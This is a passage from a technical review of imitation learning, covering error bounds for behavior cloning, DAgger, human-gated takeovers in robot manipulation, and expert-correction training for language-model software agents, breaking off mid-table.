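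The table seems to favour the first family, but ε measures something different in each row, so the bounds are not a ranking. Take a learner in CLIFF that falls on its first step in one run out of ten and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Over 100 steps, its expected extra cost is 10. Ignoring constant factors, the three bounds describe it as follows:

- On the learner's own runs, it is in the wrong state 10% of the time, so ε = 0.1 and εT = 10.
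- On the expert's states, it chooses one wrong action in 1,000, so ε = 0.001 and εT² = 10.
- On its own states, it also makes one wrong choice in 1,000, because nothing it does at the bottom matters. With u = 100, εuT = 10.

A better bound therefore helps only if the corresponding ε is as easy to reduce, and it may not be for the first family. Swamy and colleagues imagine a tree in which every action leads to a new state and the expert always takes the rightmost branch. To match rewards, the learner has to search over whole paths, and with four actions and 20 steps there are about 1.1 trillion. A method that matches action values can consider each step separately, which leaves 4 × 20 = 80 options.

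### How many demonstrations does cloning need?

The εT² bound for cloning takes the error rate ε as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead studied how performance depends on the number of demonstrations, and found that cloning needs far fewer than the quadratic bound suggests.

They studied cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Language models train with the same loss. The main result also assumes that the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always acts the same way in the same state, and that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy (*realizability*).

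Let n be the number of demonstrated runs, R the largest possible total cost of a run, and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(learner) − J(expert) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

If each step costs at most 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.4 for runs of 100 steps and 2.8 for runs of 200.

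The older analysis limits the error rate per step, to roughly log|Π| / n, and then multiplies it by T². Foster and colleagues limit the chance of a mistake in the whole run directly:

1. Minimizing the logarithmic loss is the same as finding the policy under which the demonstrated runs, taken as wholes, are most probable. Standard statistical results then show that the learner's distribution of runs gets close to the expert's at a rate of about log|Π| / n.
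2. For a deterministic expert, this closeness limits the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once during a run.
3. That chance is the same whether one counts disagreements on the learner's runs or on the expert's, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. The change from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds no factor of T.
4. A run with a disagreement costs at most R more than the expert's.

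This argument doesn't require the learner to recover from mistakes. One mistake may still ruin the whole run, as in CLIFF, but with enough demonstrations, few runs contain any mistakes.

The size of Π matters, however. If the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural networks do, log|Π| need not grow with T. But if it has a separate policy for each step, as in forward training, log|Π| grows in proportion to T and the penalty is quadratic again. DAgger can then do better, because its bound has u in place of R.

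### Why interaction can fail to help

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on the linear bound. They built problems with two states, two actions, two possible expert policies and u = 1, in which every method loses at least an amount proportional to T/n.

This can happen even when every mistake is easy to undo. Suppose that one run in n begins in an unusual situation, such as fog, which lasts for the whole run. Each wrong action in fog counts as one mistake, but the expert could act correctly on the next step. After n runs, there is still about a 37% chance that the learner has never seen fog. It then has to guess what to do, and if it guesses wrong, it makes a mistake at all T steps of one run in n. Putting the learner in control doesn't make fog more common.

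If the expert sometimes acts randomly, cloning needs a number of demonstrations proportional to T² in the worst case, and so does every interactive method. When the expert can quickly offset the effects of any one action, the number cloning needs grows only in proportion to T.

Foster and colleagues tested cloning on runs of 50 to 500 steps in tasks including Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. The demonstrations came from experts trained by reinforcement learning, which always chose their preferred action. Each learner had the same network design as its expert but started from random parameters, so it could in principle represent the expert exactly.

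The gap between learner and expert in Walker2d was about the same at every run length, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly on longer runs. The team rescaled the rewards to make the expert's average total 1 at every length, so a constant gap means the total loss grows in proportion to T. Longer runs contain more examples of what to do, which may explain the improvement in BeamRider.

In two other tests, longer runs did make the gap larger. One was a car game with obstacles, where the effect was slight, and in the other a language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the task gets longer, and a rough measure of the networks' complexity also rose. They didn't train any interactive learners in these tests, so the results support the prediction about cloning but not the claim that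 interaction would add nothing.

### When the learner can't represent the expert

Real learners often break the realizability assumption. The forest drone's controller had no memory, so it couldn't copy a pilot who remembered trees after they left the camera's view. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) distinguishes such errors from those caused by scarce data or imperfect training. It calls the first kind irreducible because no better algorithm or extra computation can remove them.

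Spencer and colleagues distinguish two situations in which the learner can't represent the expert's policy. In the milder one, the expert visits every state that the learner visits, though perhaps rarely. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, cloning's extra cost is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. With T = 100, u = 5, ε = 0.001 and C = 2, the two limits are 1 and 10, so the extra cost is at most 1. A learner with a simulator can do better by correcting for the difference between how often it and the expert visit each state, without asking the expert anything new.

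In the harder situation, the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, like s₂ in LOOP. The learner can't eliminate its errors, and the demonstrations don't show how to repair them, so Spencer and colleagues conclude that it needs to interact with the expert.

The logarithmic loss doesn't remove this problem. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) reports simple cases in which errors again grow with the length of the run when the learner can't represent the expert. A learner with unlimited computing power could avoid this growth, but efficient algorithms can reduce it only up to a limit.

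Interaction can also help when there is no long series of actions over which errors could build up. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, treat a language model's whole answer as a single action. They compare supervised fine-tuning, which is cloning on an expert model's answers, with *on-policy distillation*, in which the learner writes its own answers and the expert model scores them by the probability it assigns to them.

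To make sure that the learner could represent its expert, the team first trained a small model by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles or mathematics problems, then used it as the expert for a fresh copy of the original model. Fine-tuning on the expert's answers matched the expert's performance, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. In a test on grade-school mathematics problems, the expert was instead DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model that solves over 95% of them. Fine-tuning left the learner much less accurate than this expert.

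Their explanation is that a strong expert may rarely give answers that a weaker learner could learn to produce. Suppose the expert nearly always solves a problem with a shortcut the learner can't produce, but would recognize a longer solution as sound. A fixed set of demonstrations will contain almost no longer solutions, but if the learner writes one itself, the expert can score it. Learning from these scores works only if they match the quality of the answers, or are wrong only in ways the learner can't exploit.

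### Imperfect experts and other reasons to interact

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, disagree that a representable expert makes interaction unnecessary. They say that on-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning even when the expert and learner are the same kind of network, and they attribute this to errors in the expert's own output. (Adam Block worked on both this paper and the one by Foster and colleagues.)

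In one model, the expert takes the right action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws one from a noise distribution. The goal is for the learner to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. Noise injection avoids noisy labels by recording the action the expert intended, but in this model the labels include the noisy actions.

The number of demonstrations that cloning needs in this setting can grow exponentially, roughly as 1 / (1 − η)ᵀ, where (1 − η)ᵀ is the chance that a whole demonstration is free of noise. With η = 0.1, about one demonstration in 190 is clean at 50 steps, and one in 38,000 at 100 steps. If the learner can ask the noisy expert about its own states, and knows what the noise is like, the number of rounds grows only as about T². Sriraman and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on modular addition and mathematics problems, where interaction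 helped a great deal with a noisy expert but made little difference with a clean one.

The two results are compatible if the experts in the first study made few errors, although neither team tested the other's setting directly.

Foster and colleagues constructed cases in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the length of a run. In one, a run has only two steps. The expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but repairing a wrong first action is simple. Cloning has to learn the pattern, which can take arbitrarily many demonstrations, while DAgger can learn the repair from a handful of runs without learning the pattern. In another case, the expert follows one of two policies, and a learner can tell which almost at once by deliberately going to a state that the expert never visits, but nothing in DAgger directs it there.

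They call these examples somewhat contrived. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) lists a related condition that might be more common, in which the learner can represent the expert's action values but not its policy.

Comparisons also depend on how one counts the expert's effort. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, so labeling one state counts as much as demonstrating 500. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labeled states instead and proves that a version of DAgger that uses one label per round can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. In simulated walking tasks, interaction kept its advantage as long as labeling a state took the expert only modestly more effort than demonstrating a step.

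### Continuous actions

These results on cloning require the learner to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. That is possible when the actions are buttons or words, but a robot that sets a motor's force will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner estimates a smooth function from n exact samples. Its average error can be as small as about 1/n, yet the chance that it outputs exactly the right number may be zero. The fraction of wrong actions is then 1, so bounds based on that fraction are uninformative.

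Small errors can also grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems that seem easy. The environment and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. Even so, for any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy with at most a fixed amount of random noise, at least one problem in the family gives

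error when in control ≥ C × 1.05ᵀ × achievable error on the expert's states,

up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. Here C doesn't depend on T. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two environments, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which environment it is in. Each expert keeps its own environment stable but would destabilize the other one. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy either expert. A learner that copies the demonstrations well therefore reacts to its own errors in a way that makes them grow in at least one of the environments. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control led to larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller errors later.

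So a small recoverability constant doesn't protect a learner that only has demonstrations. The expert could correct every error in these problems, just as it could in LOOP, but the demonstrations don't show the learner how. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the environment itself can be unstable, as it is for a robot that would fall without control, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for every method that learns from demonstrations alone. This includes versions of adversarial imitation that don't practise in the environment. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states avoid the problem, which is how noise injection helps.

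The theorems show that such problems exist, but not that most robots behave this way. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the relative loss of behavior cloning did not grow over 500 steps.

### How often do errors shrink?

When the environment is stable by itself, the learner can keep its errors from growing exponentially by reacting less often. In *action chunking*, the policy looks at the current state, chooses a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before looking again. Zhang and colleagues, who also studied noise injection in the same work, proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth, because errors die away before the policy can react to them badly. They argue that many robot arms meet the stability condition, since a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards its commanded position.

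In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested how often small errors shrink in 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as lifting a cube, hanging up a tool and opening a drawer. From a given state, Goyal compared a normal run with one that used the same actions except for an error in the first, about as large as a trained policy's typical error. Goyal called the state stable if the distance between the runs at least halved over 24 steps, according to a fitted trend, and unstable if it at least doubled. States with smaller or statistically uncertain changes counted as unresolved.

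On every task, at most 5.5% of states were stable, whether they came from demonstrations or from a policy's own runs. Between 3% and 31% were unstable, and the rest were unresolved. The unstable share was higher, between 40% and 85%, when measured over only the first eight steps, because the runs tended to separate quickly and then stay about the same distance apart. The stable share was low over both periods.

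Goyal repeated the test with policies that replanned after every step, which gave them a chance to correct the error. States that could confidently be classified as stable were again rare, with 3 to 88 per task compared with hundreds of others. Replanning often stopped errors from growing but almost never made growing errors shrink. Most of these policies had been trained only on demonstrations without added disturbances, and Goyal suggests training them on disturbed states and the corresponding corrective actions.

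These measurements are evidence against the assumption that errors shrink at a steady rate everywhere, but they don't show that the policies fail to recover well enough to complete a task. Goyal did not measure how the errors affected success. An arm that stays two millimetres off its original path may still grasp the cube, though the same error might make it miss during a precise insertion.

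## Experts who take over mid-task: robot manipulation and software agents

DAgger needs an expert to label every state the learner reaches, which people do slowly and often badly. People find it more natural to watch the learner work, take the controls when it gets into trouble, and continue the task from there. The expert's actions after the takeover become training data. Each correction still starts where the learner's mistakes led, but the expert is in control while making it and can feel the machine respond.

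Engineers have trained cars and robots this way for years. Since 2025, researchers have also applied the idea to language models that repair software, with a larger model as the expert.

### Letting the expert decide when to step in

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, proposed the basic version, human-gated DAgger, to give the expert the kind of feedback that the forest drone's pilot had lacked. Sharing control at random between expert and learner provides only some of that feedback, because the car may seem to respond late when the driver turns the wheel. People adapt to the lag, for instance by turning too far, and the learner then copies the exaggerated turns. Switching control can also make a car unstable, even if the expert and the learner would each drive it steadily alone.

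Human-gated DAgger gives the expert uninterrupted control instead:

1. The learner trains on ordinary demonstrations and then drives while the expert watches.
2. When the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, they take over completely and steer it back to a safe and stable one.
3. The expert hands control back to the learner.
4. A computer adds the states and actions from the takeovers to the training data and leaves out everything the learner did.
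5. The learner trains again on the whole collection, and the process repeats.

As in DAgger, training does not credit an action for its later consequences. But the data depend on the expert's sense of danger, which determines when a takeover starts and ends.

It also leaves the moments before a takeover unlabelled. If a car drifts for two seconds before the driver grabs the wheel, the data include the driver's return from the edge of the road but no labels for those two seconds, when a smaller correction would have been enough. DAgger would have labelled them, and its guarantee relies on labels from all the learner's states, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly. Kelly and colleagues add that the method is unsuitable for tasks where a person can't spot danger and react in time.

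They tested it on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles spaced about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. The learner received seven measurements, such as the car's heading and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. In the tests with a real car, the obstacles existed only in a simulation. The expert watched the simulation and drove with a second steering wheel, while a safety driver monitored the car.

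Every method started with the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labelled states, and then added about 2,000 more states in each of five rounds. Each final policy drove roughly a kilometre in testing. The policy trained only by cloning left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the human-gated policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving for the results to be statistically significant.

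In simulation, human-gated DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the lag had begun to degrade the expert's labels, though they didn't measure label quality directly.

The timing of takeovers also helped identify dangerous states. The learner was a group of neural networks, and each time the expert stepped in, Kelly and colleagues recorded how much the networks' outputs differed. They averaged the last quarter of these values to get a danger threshold. When they started the simulated car in states above the threshold, it had 12 times as many collisions per metre as when they started it in similar states below the threshold. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but the result shows that an expert who decides when to intervene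 provides information about which states are dangerous as well as what to do in them.

### Backing up before trying again

An expert who takes over usually pushes on with the task from wherever the learner went wrong. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, had people undo some progress first. They distinguish two kinds of movement by where they end. A *recovery* segment brings the robot to a state like those that came earlier in the demonstrations, and a *correction* segment brings it to a state like those that come later. (Both can be recovery in the broader sense used so far.) Their method has two rules:

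- After taking over, the operator first backs the robot up to a familiar state and then completes the current step of the task.
- The run ends as soon as the operator has finished.

The first rule relies on backing up being easier to learn than doing the step correctly. To get a hanger into the collar of a shirt, the robot has to hit a narrow target, but many positions of the hanger above the shirt are good enough for another attempt. A robot that can back up can also try repeatedly. Suppose it inserts the hanger correctly on 60% of attempts. If it always backs up successfully after a miss, and the attempts are independent, three in a row fail 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a robot that misjudges a shirt's position once may well do so again.

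The second rule is to end the run after the operator helps, so that the learner trains on states it reaches by itself. If the run continued, later steps would begin from states the operator had partly brought about, and the operator would spend time on those instead.

Ordinary demonstrations contain little recovery or correction. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery segment in 3.68% of the runs and a correction in 16.58%. Even takeovers contain few recovery segments if operators receive no instructions. In a simulated task, operators produced three to ten times as much correction as recovery when they didn't have to back up first, and one to two times as much when they did.

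The robot had two arms and three cameras. An operator held virtual-reality controllers and took over by pressing a button. To show which positions were familiar, software drew a map over the camera image of where the grippers had spent their time in the original demonstrations. There were three real tasks, each with several steps that depend on one another:

- Hanging a shirt. The robot lifts a hanger off a rack, passes it to the other gripper, works it into each side of the collar and hangs the shirt up.
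- Sealing a container. It puts on a lid, snaps down two tabs, turns the container and snaps down the other two.
- Packing a takeaway box. It separates one box from a stack, moves a burger into it with a spatula, and closes and locks the lid.

Hu and colleagues tested each policy in 60 trials per real task. On shirt hanging, they compared three ways of using the same amount of human effort. Human-gated DAgger did better than collecting additional complete demonstrations, and RaC did better than both. RaC matched the performance of complete demonstrations with at most half as much data. They didn't have the resources to repeat the comparison with complete demonstrations on the other real tasks. They also tested removing the two rules on a simulated assembly task, and concluded that both mattered.

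RaC's robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of trials after five hours of human data. Of two earlier systems, ALOHA Unleashed reached 75% with about 89 hours, and GR-3 reached about 64% with 116 hours. These comparisons are rough. Hu and colleagues estimated ALOHA Unleashed's hours by assuming a minute per demonstration, and they read GR-3's success rate off a chart. The robots were also different, and GR-3's had to turn its base towards the rack. With 60 trials, the 95% confidence interval for RaC's success rate runs from about 66% to 87%, so the evidence that RaC needs less data is much stronger than the evidence that it succeeds more often.

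Several signs suggest that the robot learned to retry. Videos on the project page for *RaC* show it working without help, repeatedly missing the left shoulder of a shirt, pulling the hanger back and trying again. In the simulated task, successful runs took longest with RaC and were typically shortest for the policy trained on complete demonstrations, which can probably succeed only when nothing goes badly wrong. One of that policy's successes was also long, because the arms kept pressing until the part went in. As training progressed, the average number of recovery segments in successful runs rose along with the success rate.

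Hu and colleagues compare this last pattern to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But the correlation is between policies from different rounds of training, and later policies had more data of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrying. To measure that, someone would have to stop the same policy from backing up and count how many more runs fail.

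### When the learner can't see what the expert remembers

Takeovers can also help to test explanations of why a training method works. In action chunking, a robot carries out several actions before looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the benefit of this method to errors growing more slowly. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put more weight on the explanation that experts remember what has already happened, while most learned policies see only the last one or two moments.

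Suppose an expert pauses for ten steps before inserting a part. The camera images look the same throughout, so a learner that sees only two time steps can't tell whether the pause has just begun or should be over. If it chooses a new action at every step, it may keep waiting until time runs out, but it gets through the pause if it commits to a long sequence of actions beforehand.

Zeng and colleagues used human-gated DAgger to compare the two explanations. Training on corrections of the learner's own failures should reduce the growth of errors. If that growth were the main reason for committing to long sequences of actions, a learner trained this way should do best when it takes a new observation after every step, or nearly every step.

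The simulated furniture-assembly task was to pick up a table leg, insert it into the table top and screw it in. Two programs served as experts. One based its actions on the current and previous states, which the learner could also see. The other had hidden pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements, to imitate human habits. The learner trained on 200 demonstrations from one expert or the other.

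Without corrections, the learner that copied the simple program did best when it looked again after every step. The learner that copied the program with hidden habits did best with sequences of intermediate length, as did one trained by a human operator.

The team then ran three rounds of 40 corrections each, separately for each of five sequence lengths from 1 to 15 steps. They marked the moment in each failed run when the expert should step in, reset the simulation to that moment and let the expert program finish the task. The corrections shifted the preference slightly towards shorter sequences for the learner with the simple expert and made no noticeable difference for the other. They fixed ordinary mistakes such as missed insertions, but didn't stop the learner from idling or repeatedly lining up the leg, perhaps because the corrections themselves included more hidden pauses and alignment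 movements.

The forest drone had a similar problem, since no label could make up for its lack of memory. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of a longer history on a real robot that had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle, with 20 trials per setting. Increasing the history from two moments to eight raised the success rate from 50% to 90% when the robot looked again after every two actions, but lowered it from 75% to 60% when it looked after every eight.

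The study tested corrections on only one simulated task. Growing errors also mattered more when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations instead of 200, even the learner that copied the simple program did best when it committed to four steps at a time.

### Switching models partway through a software task

A software agent is a language model that uses tools to search files, run commands and edit code, and receives the results. Each action and its result make up a *turn*, and a single repair can take up to 80 turns. The agent's state includes the whole conversation so far, because all of it is input for the next turn. If an agent spends ten turns reading the wrong file, those turns are part of its input when it chooses the eleventh action. This resembles the self-driving car that kept braking because its last action was part of its input.

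Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far cloned agents drift from their expert. The expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the learners were two smaller models trained on its runs. The team ran each model 50 times on ten problems, converted the history at every turn into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the distributions. The gap between learner and expert shrank briefly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together. Covariate shift would produce a gap that grows along the run, though some of the gap may reflect harmless differences in wording or working style.

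Their remedy is a single takeover at a random moment:

1. The learner starts work on a problem.
2. At a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30, the expert model takes over and works to the end. It receives the history in its own usual format, and nothing tells it that another model took the earlier turns.
3. Automated tests check the repaired program, and the team discards the run if any test fails.
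4. The learner trains on the expert's turns only. Its own turns remain as input, so it learns what to do after a beginning like that.

In one run, a program that checks configuration files was also checking files it had been given a list to skip. The learner spent 29 turns looking for the cause, repeatedly reading the same few files from the top in 50-line pieces. The expert took over partway through one of these files, read the rest and found that the code accepted the setting for files to skip as a single block of text but not as a list. It wrote a short script to reproduce the fault, changed the code and tested it until everything passed.

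Takeovers here start at random times, whereas in a human-gated takeover the expert steps in because something looks wrong. Some therefore start when the learner is doing well, and the expert has nothing to recover from.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults and requests reported to open-source projects. An agent solves a problem if its change to the code, called a *patch*, passes tests that it hasn't seen. Their larger learner had 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and had already trained on 2,000 of the expert's runs. Further training had these results:

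| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 runs by the expert alone | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 runs by the expert alone | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 runs by the expert alone | 40.0% |

With almost the same number of runs, the mixture that included takeovers solved 20 more of the 500 problems than cloning did, a difference of 4 percentage points. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so chance could explain the gap. The smaller learner, with 7 billion parameters, showed a similar advantage, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

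Lauffer and colleagues also report that later takeovers helped more. The learner solved 32.6% of problems after training on takeovers from turns 16 to 30, compared with 31.0% for turns 0 to 6, but this difference of eight problems is too small to rely on. Late takeovers expose the learner to more of its own mistakes, so a larger difference would have been useful evidence that this exposure helps.

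The failures also show no clear improvement in recovery. The team had another model, GPT-5, assign a cause to each unsolved run. Among runs that ended without a patch, the share stuck in a loop was 50.0% after cloning and 51.9% or 53.7% after training that included takeovers. An agent that had learned to escape unproductive searches should have had a lower share than the cloned one.

### Sharing control turn by turn

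*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. At every turn, the expert model writes the action it would take. The system then chooses at random whether to carry out that action or the learner's own. Either way, the learner is trained to reproduce the expert's action for that turn.

Because the expert is a program, labelling every turn costs mainly computing time.

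The expert was Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the learners were two smaller models from the same family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training used 2,338 problems from SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks with tests. There were five rounds of 512 runs each. Li and colleagues also tried a single switch from learner to expert, as Lauffer and colleagues had done, with up to 40 turns for the learner first. They tested on the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that they could get to run:

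| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single switch from learner to expert | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

(In on-policy distillation, the learner acts alone and the expert scores what it writes.)

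Plain cloning also accounted for most of the improvement over the original models. Turn-by-turn mixing added another 4.4 points for the 4B learner and 6.4 for the 8B learner. Assuming independent samples, the standard error of each difference is just under 3 points, so the smaller one could be chance and the larger one probably isn't. The methods ranked in the same order for both learners, which is further evidence of a real, modest gain.

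The most direct evidence about covariate shift comes from comparing the 4B learner with its expert on the learner's own states. Li and colleagues had the learner work on 100 problems at several stages of training. At each *token* (a word or part of a word), they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and the expert's probabilities for the next token. A value of 0.10 means that the tokens the learner chooses are typically about 11% more probable under the learner than under the expert.

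With cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With turn-by-turn mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. More training on the expert's runs was therefore making the cloned model a worse copy of the expert in the situations that the model's own actions led to. Turn-by-turn mixing prevented this, as the theory of DAgger predicts. However, the divergence only measures agreement with the expert, which may not be able to rescue a run that has gone wrong.

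The learner also had less control than the name DAgger suggests. The expert took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. With the expert at 60%, the learner's average streak was 1/0.6, or about 1.7 turns, and its chance of taking any five given turns in a row was 0.4⁵, or about 1%. It was therefore very unlikely to spend 29 turns rereading the same files before the expert acted, and the training states included many small deviations but few long ones. DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover this schedule because it assumes that the expert's average share of turns goes to zero.

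Li and colleagues chose this mixture because a weak learner working alone often makes no progress and leaves the expert with only hopeless situations to label. Early in training, after about 3,000 samples, the mixed method solved 20% of a 100-problem subset, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation. Ross and colleagues saw a similar problem with Mario, who got stuck in the same places when early policies had no help.

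The study's comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker. The reinforcement-learning baseline trained on 293 problems, while the other methods trained on 2,338. Li and colleagues followed an existing recipe that selects problems of moderate difficulty, since a learner gets no useful signal from problems it always fails or always solves. The baseline's poor results show that this recipe did little for these small models, but not that imitation beats reinforcement learning when both train on the same problems.

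The failure analysis is no better as evidence of recovery. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the 4B learner's unsolved runs. They report that, among runs that ended without a patch, loops caused 22.7% of failures after turn-by-turn mixing, 30.5% after cloning and 44.3% after on-policy distillation. But nearly every run of the trained models ended in a patch. After turn-by-turn mixing, only 2.1% of the 466 runs, or about ten, did not. Since 22.7% of ten is 2.3, the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of runs. Their conclusion that running out of space for the conversation is now the main obstacle has the same problem. Their figures for syntax and runtime errors have a firmer basis because they cover more than 300 submitted patches per method. These errors made up 20.3% of wrong patches after cloning and 15.9% after turn-by-turn mixing.

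Neither software study measures recovery separately. An agent can solve a larger share of problems by making fewer mistakes, by repairing them, or by copying a good expert more closely. A direct test would start a cloned agent and one trained with takeovers from the same conversations, in which a learner has already gone wrong, and count how often each finishes the repair. Jain and colleagues did something similar for robots when they reset an arm to a point shortly before its failure.

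All these learners also perform far worse than the best current software agents. A small model that copies a much stronger one has many errors to correct, and takeovers may help less when the learner is already nearly as good as its expert.

### Which runs become training data

An expert's takeover contains no score, but a team can still use one to decide which takeovers to keep, just as Oh and colleagues kept only the demonstrations that cleared the table.

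Suppose that, in a given state, an expert uses two ways of fixing a fault equally often. The first leads to a passing program 60% of the time and the second 30% of the time. Out of 200 runs, the first produces 60 successes and the second 30. A learner trained only on the successes sees the first way twice as often as the second, so it will tend to choose it two-thirds of the time instead of half. Keeping only the successful runs makes the learner favour an action that more often leads to success later, even though training never gave it a reward.

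The studies differ in how much of this selection they use:

| Study | Condition for use in training |
|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | None for takeovers |
| Hu and colleagues | None for takeovers; the robot's own runs only if it completed the whole task unaided |
| Zeng and colleagues | Demonstrations by the simple program only if they succeeded |
| Lauffer and colleagues | All tests passed, for takeovers and cloning alike |
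| Li and colleagues, cloning | All tests passed |
| Li and colleagues, mixed control | A valid patch submitted, whether right or wrong |

Lauffer and colleagues select runs the most strictly. On their first set of problems, 62.3% of the runs with a takeover passed the tests. On a harder set that they added later, only 12% passed, and they discarded the rest. They regard this selection as an advantage over labelling single turns, because tests can check a finished repair but not one action in the middle of it. Their results are evidence that takeovers add something to cloning when both use the same tests, but don't show how well takeovers would work without tests.

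Lauffer and colleagues also removed some runs that passed the tests, because an agent could go round in circles on an easy problem and still solve it. They removed runs with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. These made up only 3.6% of the larger learner's data, but keeping them lowered its success rate from 40.0% to 36.4%. With the rule against repetition, the researchers, rather than the expert, add a little more knowledge of how the task should be done.

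Training on the learner's own turns was even more harmful. When the larger model trained on its part of each run as well as the expert's, its success rate fell to 31.8%, about where it had started, although all those runs had ended in success. Runs were selected by their final outcome, so the training data included detours that the expert later made up for. Hu and colleagues avoid this by using the robot's actions only from runs that needed no takeover. Even that precaution might not work for software agents, because when Lauffer and colleagues separately trained the larger model only on its own successful runs, it became much worse.

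Removing failed runs can also change the behavior the learner copies. Zeng and colleagues point out that even if an expert decides only from the current state, the remaining data may not look that way, because whether an action stays in the data depends on how the rest of the run went. They expect little effect in their own data, since their simple programs succeeded more than 90% of the time. But they suggest it as one reason why Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that long action sequences helped even when the expert decided only from the current state. That expert succeeded about 70% of the time on a tool-hanging task, so more of its runs were failures.

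Li and colleagues' mixed runs come closest to takeover training without a judgement of success. Each run had to end in a submitted patch, which rewards finishing, but no test checked whether the patch worked. Both learners still solved far more problems than before training. Correct outcomes influenced the cloned comparison models more, because those models were trained only on repairs that passed.

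That difference complicates the comparison with cloning. The tests left 684 of the expert's runs for cloning, while the mixed method could use up to 2,560. Li and colleagues compared the methods after equal amounts of training, and cloning levelled off at about 20% on the 100-problem subset while the mixed method reached 26%. But cloning repeated its smaller set of runs more often, so some of the mixed method's advantage may come from more varied data instead of the learner's share of control. Boyalakuntla and colleagues separated these two factors for their robot arm by holding the number of labels fixed, but nobody has yet reported the same test for software agents.

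## Is imitation-taught recovery free of reward maximization?

DAgger, noise injection and adversarial imitation have all trained learners, without a task reward, to recover from at least some of their mistakes. DAgger and noise injection do this without maximizing reward, but adversarial imitation maximizes a reward for resembling the expert.

It also covers only the learner's own training. Many of the experts had themselves learned from a task reward.

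### What each update uses

Li and colleagues, who trained software agents by mixing control turn by turn, wrote several training methods as versions of one formula. Each round of training changes the policy π to maximize

the average of w(s, a) × log π(a | s).

Here s is a state in the training data, a is an action paired with that state, and w(s, a) is a weight. A positive weight makes the action more probable in that state, and a negative weight less probable. The full formula can also include a penalty that limits how far the policy changes. The states, actions and weights stay fixed during an update. The methods differ in who chooses the states, who supplies the actions and how the weights are set.

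Li and colleagues compared cloning, DAgger, on-policy distillation and policy-gradient learning, which is a common kind of reinforcement learning. Noise injection and GAIL fit the same formula:

| Method | Who chooses the states | Whose action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
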